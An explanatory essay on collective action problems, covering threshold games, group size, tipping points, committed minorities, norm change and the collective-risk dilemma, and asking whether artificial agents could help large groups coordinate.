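# Can artificial agents supply the coordination that large groups lack? Collective action problems with tipping points

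## Why do large groups fail to act when everyone would gain?

A collective action problem arises when all members of a group would gain if enough of them acted, but each has reason not to act, or not to act first. Organising a strike, keeping air clean and preserving fish stocks are examples. In 1739, David Hume described the problem using a meadow that its owners want to drain. Two neighbours can manage it, because each knows what the other thinks and sees that the project will fail if he drops out. In a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Hume argued that a thousand could not, because they would struggle to agree on so complicated a design and each would look for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". Economists, political scientists and biologists have since modelled the problem mathematically, and computer scientists now ask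 whether software could do some of the coordinating.

Social media is a current example. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, who knew that their answers could lead to real payments. TikTok users wanted $55 on average to switch off their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They wanted $39 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participating students at the university to leave. But the average user would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off for all participating students, including themselves.

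Large groups can fail to act for two different reasons. One student might gladly leave TikTok if she were sure her friends were leaving too, and stay only because she doubts they will. A campus full of such students has a coordination failure, in which the group stays in a worse outcome because nobody gains by changing alone, although all would gain by changing together. Another student might want the campus free of TikTok but keep his own account even if everyone else left, so reassurance about his friends would not change his decision. He is free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it.

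The campus seems to have both kinds of user. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), the fuller account of the experiment, reports that 92% of TikTok users wanted money to leave alone and 72% still wanted it when the others were asked to leave too, so about a fifth would leave without payment if they expected others to join them. But 60% would pay to have everyone off TikTok. Since the 72% and the 60% must overlap, at least 32% of users would pay to have everyone off and yet want payment to leave along with the others. Some of these may be doubters, since they were told only that others would get the request, never that others had left. The dollar amounts are also less reliable than their ranking, because only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and just 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer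 a world without the platform when asked directly.

The term "collective action problem" has no single meaning in this field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves it for conflicts of interest and calls failures of information "coordination problems". Economists who study groups with a target use the term for both, with good reason, because these groups face both.

### A game with a target

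Suppose your boss emails the staff to say that he needs two union representatives. In *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem*, Dufwenberg and Patel (2014) use this story to introduce the threshold game, in which people get the shared benefit only if at least a set number of them contribute or their contributions reach a set total. Your offer to volunteer matters only if exactly one other person comes forward, because with no others there are too few volunteers, and with two others there are already enough.

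The general version goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. There are *n* people, and each decides, without seeing the others' choices, whether to act. Acting costs *c*. If at least *m* people act, everyone receives a benefit *b*, including those who did nothing, and *b* is larger than *c*. One person's payoff then depends on how many of the others act:

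| | Fewer than *m* − 1 others act | Exactly *m* − 1 others act | *m* or more others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | −*c* | *b* − *c* | *b* − *c* |
| Does not act | 0 | 0 | *b* |

Acting is the better choice only in the middle column, where the person is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the group reaches the target.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If each person makes a definite choice and the target *m* is at least two, this game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody acts, because a lone volunteer would lose *c* and change nothing. In the other, exactly *m* people act. Each of them is pivotal, so stopping would save *c* but lose the larger *b*, while anyone who joined them would lose *c* and gain nothing. No other number is stable, because anyone acting could stop and save *c* without changing whether the group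 reaches the target.

So the good outcome can sustain itself once the group gets there. Getting there is one difficulty, and the choice of who acts is another. Ten people with a target of three can fill the places in 120 different ways, and everyone prefers the ways that leave him or her out. If the target is the whole group, this quarrel disappears, since nobody can enjoy the benefit without acting, and doubt about the others is the only obstacle left. (A target in this sense comes from nature or from the rules of the game. It differs from a tipping point, the level of participation beyond which further participation follows by itself. In the collective-risk dilemma, a laboratory relative of the game, a group must pay a target sum over several rounds or risk losing what its members have kept.)

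With some public goods, there is no target to reach and the benefit rises evenly with each contribution. Suppose ten people can each give $10, and every gift brings $3 to each of the ten. A gift creates $30 of benefit but returns only $3 to the giver, who is $7 worse off whatever the others do. No belief about the others would therefore make a selfish person contribute. The only equilibrium is that nobody gives, although each person would end up $20 ahead if everyone gave. A coordinator who only passes on information can help a group with a target, but not a selfish group with an even-returns good, where somebody has to change the payoffs.

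### What size does

People in a large group rarely know that exactly *m* − 1 others will act. They have to guess. If each of the others acts independently with probability *p*, then the probability of being pivotal, in the formula that Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, work from, is

P(pivotal) = C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) × *p*^(*m* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*)

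where C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) is the number of ways to pick *m* − 1 people from the other *n* − 1. For a selfish person, acting pays if *b* times this probability exceeds *c*.

With 100 people, a target of 50 and *p* equal to one half, the probability that one person's action decides the outcome is about 0.08, so acting makes sense only if the benefit to each person exceeds roughly 12.5 times the cost. In a group a hundred times larger, with 10,000 people and a target of 5,000, the probability is ten times smaller, about 0.008, and the benefit must exceed roughly 125 times the cost.

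These figures are the best case for the large group, because they assume that expected turnout equals the target. If *p* is 0.4 instead, the probability that one member's choice is decisive drops to about 0.013 in the group of 100 and to below one in 10^90 in the group of 10,000. A member of a large group who expects the effort to fall somewhat short therefore has practically no selfish reason to join, and neither does one who expects it to succeed comfortably.

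The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups struggle to act because each member receives only a small fraction of what his or her contribution produces, and nobody notices whether any one member contributes. He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". On this view, large groups act only when members get a private reward for taking part, such as the cheaper insurance a trade union might offer.

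The main reply is that Olson's conclusion depends on how costs and benefits change with group size. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) accept his conclusion for goods that each member gets less of as the group grows, such as computer terminals shared by a university department. A $500 terminal gives its buyer a tenth of full access in a department of ten, but only a hundredth in a department of a hundred. To buy one for selfish reasons, the buyer would have to value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one. But many shared goods cost the same however many people enjoy them. A bridge roughly does, and so does lobbying for a tax exemption. For such goods, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay. If one computer user in a hundred would cover the whole fee for an early network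 connection, a site with ten users has about a 10% chance of getting connected, a site with a hundred has about a 60% chance, and a site with a thousand is almost certain to get connected. A study that Oliver and Marwell cite gives the reply some historical support, finding that the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations.

The reply is right about goods that one person can pay for. It is weaker where several people must act together, because Oliver and Marwell assume that each person's willingness to contribute does not depend on what others are expected to do. Nöldeke and Peña drop that assumption. They fix the number of contributors needed, make everyone identical, and look for the best equilibrium in which all act with the same probability. Each added member is another possible contributor but also gives everyone else one more person to leave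 the job to. The second effect is stronger, so the chance of success falls as the group grows, even though the good costs no more to supply. The size of the fall varies widely. When six people must contribute and contributing costs one fifth of the benefit, a group of up to 22 has some chance of success, but in a group of 23 the only such equilibrium is that nobody acts. When only two must contribute at the same cost, the chance stays above 0.72 by their formula, however large the group becomes.

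However, targets usually grow with the group, and the cost of acting varies from person to person. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) model this case in *Organizing for Collective Action*, assuming that each person knows only their own cost. If the target grows more slowly than *n*^(2/3), the chance of success approaches one as the group expands, even without any organisation, but if the target grows faster, the chance approaches zero. For example, when a group grows from a thousand to a million members, *n*^(2/3) grows a hundredfold. A target set as a fixed share of members, such as half, grows a thousandfold, so the chance of success approaches zero as the group expands. Olson's maxim therefore holds for a large and important class of problems, but not for every large group.

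### Common knowledge, cheap talk and commitment

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had people in pairs choose between a certain profit from working alone and a larger one they would get only if both chose to work together. More people took the risk after a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than after a messenger had told both partners. Chwe (1996) worked out what common knowledge means for networks, and lecture slides from the University of Illinois give a small example. Four people will each join a revolt only if at least three take part in total, and each knows only whether the people they are linked to are willing. If the four are linked in a square, each knows of three willing people, including themselves, yet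 nobody acts, because the person in the opposite corner might be unwilling, in which case the neighbours would not dare to act. If three of them are linked in a triangle, those three revolt.

Cheap talk is free, non-binding communication. It works when speakers would want to keep their word if believed. "I will come if you all come" is credible when the target is the whole group, but "I will give my $10" is not credible in the even-returns case, because the speaker profits from persuading others to give and then keeping the $10.

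Commitment prevents people from going back on their word, or penalises them for it, for instance through a deposit or a contract. Organisers can commit themselves too. Palfrey and Rosenthal studied a version of their game in which contributors get their money back if the group misses the target. As Dufwenberg and Patel point out, a volunteer then risks nothing by contributing, so fear of losing money no longer holds people back, although they may still be tempted to leave the contributing to others.

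### What a coordinator does

Helping a stuck group can involve up to four jobs: learning what people want, carrying messages between them, making their promises credible, and enforcing those promises. The TikTok experiment shows why the first job matters. Many users would pay for themselves and others to leave the platform together, but this emerged only when they were asked an unusual question. Usage figures, and even the amounts individuals would need to be paid to leave on their own, make the platform look like a clear success.

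Battaglini and Palfrey show how much a coordinator can achieve with the first two jobs alone. Their organisation asks each member whether they are willing to act. If fewer than *m* say yes, it calls on nobody, so no effort is wasted. If enough say yes, it picks exactly *m* of them at random. Each person picked knows that exactly *m* − 1 others have been called and that the action will fail if they stay home, so each has a selfish reason to turn up. The design needs no fines or contracts, but its success is limited because people can still free-ride by saying no at the start. It does much better than no organisation for groups of up to some thousands. In societies of tens of millions, where *m* grows too fast, even the best possible organisation that can only advise does hardly better than none, and they conclude that such societies need an authority with the power to compel.

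Compelling people to contribute has its own difficulties. Somebody must pay for monitoring and punishment, so enforcement replaces one free-rider problem with a more tolerable one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. For some problems no enforcer exists, and *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) gives the climate as an example. The paper adds that returning favours and grudges, which helps small groups cooperate, is hard to sustain among many people who are mostly anonymous to each other.

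Researchers have proposed artificial agents for each of these jobs. An artificial agent here is any software that makes choices in a group, from a one-line fixed rule to a language-model agent, whose choices come from a large language model. Such an agent could interview thousands of people about what they would accept and easily carry offers between them. It could also hold conditional pledges, which are promises that bind only if enough others make them too. People could turn a stated intention into a commitment through delegation, which means letting an agent act for them under instructions fixed beforehand. A mediator would go further and choose for everyone who lets it, by a rule known in advance. Committed agents do none of the four jobs directly, but they keep to one behaviour whatever the others do, which changes what the rest of the group can expect.

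Whether software helps large groups act depends largely on whom it serves. The NOMIS Foundation's *Addressing Collective Action Problems With Machine Intelligence*, a project that Hirokazu Shirado leads at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the observation that people now use AI mainly for their own convenience, and that machine intelligence for public goods may need a different design. In the shared-terminal example, an assistant loyal to one member of the large department would advise against spending $500 on a terminal for everybody, because the cost would exceed that member's own benefit.

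## How does a group tip from one behaviour to another?

In the games described so far, everyone chooses once, simultaneously. Strikes, protests and new habits take longer, and people can wait to see how many others join before they decide. This waiting can keep a willing group idle for years, but it also means a small change can set the whole group moving. Social scientists study this with threshold models, in which a person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Thresholds differ from person to person, whereas a threshold game has a single target for the whole group.

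The economist Thomas Schelling used the idea in the early 1970s to study residential segregation. In his model, people decided whether to leave a neighbourhood based on how many neighbours of their own colour were leaving. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists other cases he applied it to, including applause, jaywalking, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars. His main finding was that the same people, with the same preferences, may settle at more than one level of participation. For example, attendance at a seminar can stay high or low depending on how many people are expected to come.

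### A crowd of 100

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) adapts Schelling's thresholds into a general model. He imagines 100 people milling around in a square. Joining a riot becomes safer as the riot grows, because the police can arrest only so many, and people differ in how much safety they need. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. Whenever *k* people are rioting, *k* + 1 people have thresholds of *k* or less, so one more joins, until all 100 are rioting.

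If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical. Inferring what people want from what their group does is therefore risky. An organiser could restart the riot by winning over one person, but would need to know individual thresholds, not just the average, to tell whom to approach.

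Chance alone can produce such gaps. Suppose a city's population has the same even spread of thresholds, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will contain exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of all crowds will have one rioter or none, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that perfectly represented the city.

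### Resting points and the way back

To handle any spread of thresholds, let *x* be the share of the group taking part now, and let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*. Those are the people who will take part next, so

next period's share = *F*(*x*)

The group comes to rest wherever *F*(*x*) = *x*. On a graph, these are the points where the curve *F* meets the diagonal.

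If the thresholds in a large group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about two thirds of its members have thresholds between 25% and 55%. Anyone with a threshold below zero acts regardless of how many others do. Then *F*(*x*) = Φ((*x* − 0.40)/0.15), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, and the curve meets the diagonal three times, at about 0.4%, 34% and almost 100%.

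The middle resting point, 34%, is the tipping point, and a group that starts on either side of it moves further away. If 35% take part in one period, participation rises to 37%, 42%, 55%, 84% and 99.8% in the following periods. If 32% take part, it falls to 30%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 1%. The curve is steep near 34%, where one extra percentage point of participation brings in about 2.4 points in the next period, so any departure grows. Near the other two resting points, at the ends of the curve, an extra point brings in far less than one point, so the group returns to where it was. A resting point is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above and unstable if it crosses from below.

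A group can also tip without any push, because the curve can move. Suppose acting gradually becomes easier and everyone's threshold falls by the same amount. As the mean threshold drops from 0.40 to 0.30, still fewer than one person in ten acts. At a mean of about 0.29, the low resting point disappears and participation climbs to nearly everyone. If the mean then returns to 0.40, almost everyone still takes part, because each person sees the others doing so. Participation collapses only when the mean reaches about 0.71. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis. It means that a temporary subsidy or campaign can permanently raise participation, but also that a brief shock can destroy cooperation that the old conditions would have supported indefinitely.

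The spread of thresholds matters as much as their average. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot, keeping the mean threshold at 25% and varying the standard deviation. Roughly six people or fewer joined when the standard deviation was below about 12.2 points, but nearly everyone joined when it was just above that. A more varied crowd contains more people willing to join early, and here a tiny increase in variety produced enough early joiners to draw in the rest.

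### What committed agents do

Getting 34% of a group to act at once is a tall order. Committed agents, who act whatever the others do, can start the process with far fewer. If they are a share *z* of the group and the remaining members keep their old spread of thresholds, then

next period's share = *z* + (1 − *z*)*F*(*x*)

Participation grows past a level *x* only if this exceeds *x*. Rearranged, the condition is

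*z* > (*x* − *F*(*x*)) / (1 − *F*(*x*))

For the group in the example, the numbers are as follows.

| Participation *x* | Ordinary members willing to act, *F*(*x*) | Committed share needed to get past *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 15% | 4.8% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 12.0% |
| 25% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| 34% | 34.5% | none |

The committed share needed to keep participation rising peaks at just under 12%, when about 20% of the group is participating. A committed share of 12% is therefore enough to tip the group, even though the tipping point without committed agents is 34%, because the committed agents draw in the members with the lowest thresholds, who then draw in others. When the requirement peaks, another 8.5% of the group has already joined the committed 12%.

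A slightly smaller minority has very little effect. With 11% committed, participation settles at about 16%, so fewer than five people in a hundred have followed. With 13% committed, participation rises slowly from 13% to 31% over eleven periods, then passes 99% after only four more. At exactly 12%, the slow phase lasts roughly a hundred periods, and an observer who judged such a campaign halfway through would probably call it a failure. Once the group has tipped, the committed agents can leave and participation stays close to 100%.

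If a share *w* of the group are free-riders, who never take part whatever the others do, the map becomes (1 − *w*)*F*(*x*). In the example, once *w* passes about 35%, the high resting point disappears, and participation falls back towards zero after any temporary push. Tipping is thus a remedy for coordination failure, but it works on free-riding only when free-riders are few. It also requires that taking part becomes more attractive as others join. This is true of a riot or a social network, but not of Dufwenberg and Patel's union representatives, where a third volunteer gains nothing.

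These figures rest on the strong assumptions that everyone sees the exact level of participation in the whole group and gives each participant equal weight. Real crowds are more scattered. The Watts riot of 1965, which Granovetter cites, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. People also pay more attention to their friends. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and someone with a threshold of 50% has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting. If he counts each friend twice, he gets 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter's team added friendships to computer simulations of the original crowd, the outcome in which everyone riots proved very fragile, and with most settings the most common result was a single rioter.

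The map also assumes that thresholds stay fixed while the group changes. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) reviews models in which people's beliefs change together with their behaviour, and reports that attempts to change a norm can backfire, partly because people resist perceived threats to their freedom. A visible campaign by committed agents might therefore raise the thresholds it needs to meet. The 12% figure, which comes from one idealised group, should not be read as a forecast for real groups.

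### Overturning a convention

Testing whether committed minorities can tip groups of real people was hard outside the laboratory, because nobody can vary the size of a minority in a society and hold everything else constant. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, ran such a test with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members at random, and both partners typed a name for the face in a photograph. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, according to the paper's supplementary materials. Players saw only their partner's answer and never learned who the partner was. Every group soon agreed on a single name.

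Then confederates, acting on the researchers' instructions, began to use a different name and kept to it. In five groups they made up less than 25% of the members, and all five attempts failed. By the last round, on average only 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and most of the ordinary players adopted the new name every time. Between 72% and 100% of them did so where confederates made up 25% to 27%, and all of them did at 31%. Two of the ten groups differed by only one confederate, and the attempt failed in the group with fewer and succeeded in the other.

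The result fits a simple model used by Centola and colleagues, in which a person picks whichever name has come up most often in their last *M* encounters. They estimated *M* at about 12 from the players' behaviour, and the model predicted about 80% of individual choices. In simulations with that value of *M*, tipping the group required a committed share of 24.2%.

Wyse and Foxall later analysed this model mathematically in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024). They derived the probability that most of a person's last *M* encounters featured the new name, given the share of speakers who use it (a tie counts as one half). This probability serves as *F*(*x*), and inserting it into the formula for committed agents reproduces the 24.2%. It also shows that a longer memory raises the size of the minority needed. When people remember only the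 last encounter, any committed minority eventually wins, however small. When they remember three, the minority must exceed 11%. When they remember 100, it needs about 40%, according to simulations by Centola and colleagues.

The size of the committed minority needed to tip a group also depends on payoffs. In the experiment, neither name was better than the other. In simulations where the new option had twice the payoff of the old one, a minority of less than 10% was enough.

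The experiment is strong evidence that tipping points exist but weaker evidence about where they lie. It had only ten groups, none with a committed share between 21% and 25%. Trials averaged about 45 rounds, and in the simulations some minorities of 25% to 30% had not won everyone over by then. Centola and colleagues write that they do not expect 25% to be "a universal value for changing social conventions".

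### Staying with a harmful norm

A group can keep to a norm even when nearly all its members would be better off with a different one. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020 working paper, final version 2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler created such groups by dividing 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, into 54 small societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each period, a computer matched people at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green, until everybody would have gained from a switch. The students knew that this was happening and how fast.

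What held them back was a penalty for failing to match one's partner, which grew with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour. The first to switch therefore paid the most. If *b* is the benefit of choosing the colour one now prefers and *p* is the maximum penalty, the tipping point is

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

If the new behaviour has no benefit of its own, half the society must have switched before an individual gains by switching. If its benefit equals 40% of the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 30%.

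This experiment had no confederates, so the first movers had to come from the students. Each person's threshold was 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + *γ*) × *b*/*p*, where *γ* is the number of rounds by which that person believes their switching will speed up the change. When the tipping point is 30%, anyone who expects to speed up the change by at least a round and a half is willing to go first. When it is 43%, because the benefit *b* is only 14% of the penalty *p*, a first mover must expect to speed it up by about six rounds. Andreoni and colleagues estimated that these beliefs averaged 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, more than half of the students would go first in the easier setting and only about one in a hundred in the harder one.

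Simulations predicted that societies with a tipping point below about 35% would nearly always change, and that above this limit change would soon stop happening at all. In the experiment, none of the six societies with a tipping point of 43% changed, while all six at 30% and five of six at 23% did. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies, including six that set their own penalties. Those six could have made change easy by choosing low penalties, but they chose high ones, which produced an average tipping point of 40%, and only one of them changed. Even people who would have gained from green raised the penalties, apparently to avoid the costly transition, and some did so after losing money in mismatches.

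Other societies kept the tipping point at 43% but received some form of help. Information about what others wanted helped much more than information about what they were doing. Five of six societies changed after a poll in which members stated which colour they preferred, and four of six changed when given public information about what most people preferred at each stage. (VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary of the published study, counts ten successes out of twelve for these two measures together, one more than the working paper.) A reward for the earliest and most persistent movers produced more attempts, but only three of six societies changed, because it did nothing for the somewhat more cautious people who had to follow. With faster feedback about everyone's choices, one of six changed and there were fewer attempts, probably because would-be leaders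 saw at once that nobody was following.

Most people who switched first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in societies that changed. Researchers have tried using bots to go first, partly because a program has no earnings of its own to lose.

### Is there a universal critical share?

The 25% from the naming experiment and the 35% from the blue and green societies measure different things. The 25% is the share of committed agents needed to start a change, while the 35% is the highest tipping point that a society can be expected to reach with its own volunteers. In the worked example above, the same group had a committed share of 12% and a tipping point of 34%. In the naming game, where both names paid equally, the tipping point without confederates would have been 50% according to both the memory model and the formula of Andreoni and colleagues. Andreoni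 and colleagues report that their model also correctly predicts which of the naming groups tipped, so the two experiments support each other.

Other estimates vary far more. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) gives a range of 3.5% to 40% for the critical minority, and *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites evidence for a figure as low as 0.3% for changes in English and Spanish usage. Some of this spread comes from comparing different kinds of groups, such as simulated speakers and women in corporate leadership. But the models also predict a wide range, because the critical share depends on memory, payoffs and the exact distribution of thresholds. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that among language-model agents, it also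 depends on which convention the minority is trying to replace.

Measuring thresholds in the group at hand would be more useful. Rasooly and Rozzi (2022) did this in *Masks, cameras and social pressure* by randomly varying the share of people around a participant who were taking a given action and observing when the participant joined in. Thresholds differed greatly from person to person, as Granovetter had assumed.

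However, a threshold measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) reports a coordination experiment run around the 2020 elections in the United States. Once each group had settled on a norm, the researchers changed the payoffs of a random half of its members to give them strong reasons to choose the opposite. This was a much stronger push than having a quarter of the group committed to change. Groups moved to the new norm quickly when the options had neutral labels. Tipping became unreliable when the labels were partisan political images, although the images had no effect on anyone's earnings. Ehret and colleagues describe the differences between the two sets of groups as extreme.

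Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*. They argue that whole societies rarely have a single threshold that anyone could identify in advance, because laws, technologies, values and power all shift during a campaign. They recommend asking how close a society is to tipping, and what would bring it closer, before looking for a trigger. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiment. It is most persuasive for slow, many-sided changes such as the move away from fossil fuels, where *F* may have changed considerably by the time anyone has measured it. It is less persuasive for a workplace vote or a campus leaving a social network, where the choice is simple and the change could happen within weeks.

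## Why do groups miss a shared target they could reach?

Groups sometimes miss a shared target even when their members know exactly how much they must raise, can afford it and can see what everyone else has paid. The standard game for studying such failures is the collective-risk dilemma, which Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They had climate change in mind, but the rules fit any group that must raise a fixed sum by a deadline to prevent a shared loss.

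### The collective-risk dilemma

Six players start with 40 units of money each (€40 in the original). In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then sees what the others paid. The target is 120, half of all the money in the group, so a fair share is 20 per player, or 2 per round. If the pool holds at least 120 after the last round, the players keep whatever they have not paid in. If it holds less, they lose all their savings with probability *p*. Nobody gets a refund in either case. A player who has paid *x* in total therefore earns, on average,

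40 − *x* if the group reaches the target, and

(1 − *p*)(40 − *x*) if it does not.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, an experiment in which language models play the game, work out its equilibria for players who care only about their own average earnings. Suppose the pool is going to reach exactly 120. Anyone who pays even slightly less than planned will sink the effort, so a player who is going to cheat might as well pay nothing. That player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average, while sticking to the plan is worth 40 − *x*. Sticking to it is at least as good if

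*x* ≤ 40*p*

Six payments of at most 40*p* add up to at most 240*p*, and they have to reach 120. So reaching the target can be an equilibrium only if *p* is at least one half. When it is, everyone paying 20 is one such equilibrium.

Paying nothing is an equilibrium too. If the other five pay nothing, a single player can put in 40 at most, which leaves the pool far short. Every unit paid then only reduces what that player might get to keep. (If *p* is 1, the player ends up with nothing either way.)

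With a 90% risk, the good equilibrium leaves each player with 20 and the bad one with 4 on average, so the group is clearly better off in the good one. But the condition *x* ≤ 40*p* now allows individual payments of up to 36. Four players paying 30 each while two pay nothing is also an equilibrium, leaving the four with 10 each and the two with 40 each. So the players also have to settle who pays, and they can bargain only through their contributions.

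Huynh and colleagues also prove that, within a group, whoever pays less always earns more, as long as *p* is below 1. All members face the same pool and the same draw, so their earnings differ only because of what they paid. Someone who pays 2 less than a groupmate finishes 2 ahead if the group succeeds and 2(1 − *p*) ahead on average if it fails. Comparing earnings with groupmates can therefore mislead a player. Suppose five players pay 20, the sixth pays 18, and the pool stops at 118 with a 90% risk. The sixth player earns 2.2 on average and the others earn 2, but he would have earned 20 by paying his share. All six would have done better if nobody had paid anything, earning 4 each on average.

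### What people do

Milinski and colleagues ran the game with ten groups at each of three levels of risk.

| Risk of loss | Average earnings if all pay 20 | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 5 of 10 |

Most of these failures were reasonable, although people often cite them as evidence that groups cannot protect themselves. At 10% the players earned more by gambling, and at 50% gambling and reaching the target were worth the same on average. The five failures at 90% are puzzling. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups missed the target narrowly, which is the worst possible result because the players pay for protection and don't get it.

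One explanation is that players disagree about who should pay. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested this in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), with 240 students in Germany and a 50% risk. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds, after which players chose their own. In half of the groups it charged everyone €2 per round. In the other half it charged three players €4 per round and the rest nothing, leaving three "poor" players with €28 each and three "rich" ones with €40. Every group's pool held €36 at that point. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they intended to pay, once before the fourth round and again after the seventh.

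| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting position | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal starting position | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski's groups at the same risk, perhaps because the forced payments had changed the expected payoffs. A player who paid a fair share from the fourth round on kept €20, while one who paid nothing more kept €17 on average.

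The table is only suggestive because there were so few groups. If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as five successes against two, in the expected direction, would still occur by chance about one time in six. The behaviour inside the groups is more informative. In successful unequal groups, the rich made up for their head start, and by the end both sides had paid about €20 each. In failing ones, the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The difference appeared in the first free round, when rich players paid €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Early generosity may have won the others' trust, or it may just show that the group had generous members. Opinions about fairness also followed self-interest, as 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

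Players largely kept their pledges. Over the last three rounds, the equal groups promised €29.60 on average and paid €30, while the unequal groups promised €32.60 and paid €31.80. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that messages helped cooperative players persevere when their group had fallen behind, but did not sway the real free-riders.

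### When nobody knows the target

In real problems the target is often uncertain. Fishery managers know that a stock will collapse below some level, but not which level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that this threshold uncertainty can wipe out cooperation.

Four hundred students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. Each member lost €15 if the group didn't buy enough chips. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged individual amounts.

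When the target was 150 chips and everyone knew it, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, a single member bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the target could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77 and every group suffered the loss. The students in these groups proposed higher totals than those who knew the target. They were using proposals and pledges to get others to pay, and 82% of them then bought less than they had pledged.

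A vague target makes one more chip worth much less to its buyer. If the target is 150 and the group has 149, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip bought within that range raises the chance of safety by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 return. The ten members' cheap chips run out at exactly 100, so each further chip costs €1. It brings the ten members €2 in total, so each member wants the others to buy but does better by not buying. When the target was known, the students mainly had to trust each other, but a vague target puts them back in the even-returns game, where trust doesn't help.

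The same reasoning gives a dividing line. If *X* is the loss, *c* the price of an expensive chip, *b* its return to each member and *R* the width of the range, then buying pays only if *X*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or

*R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with five ranges centred on 150.

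| Target | Value to the buyer of one more chip | Groups sure of avoiding the loss | Members who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the 150th | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
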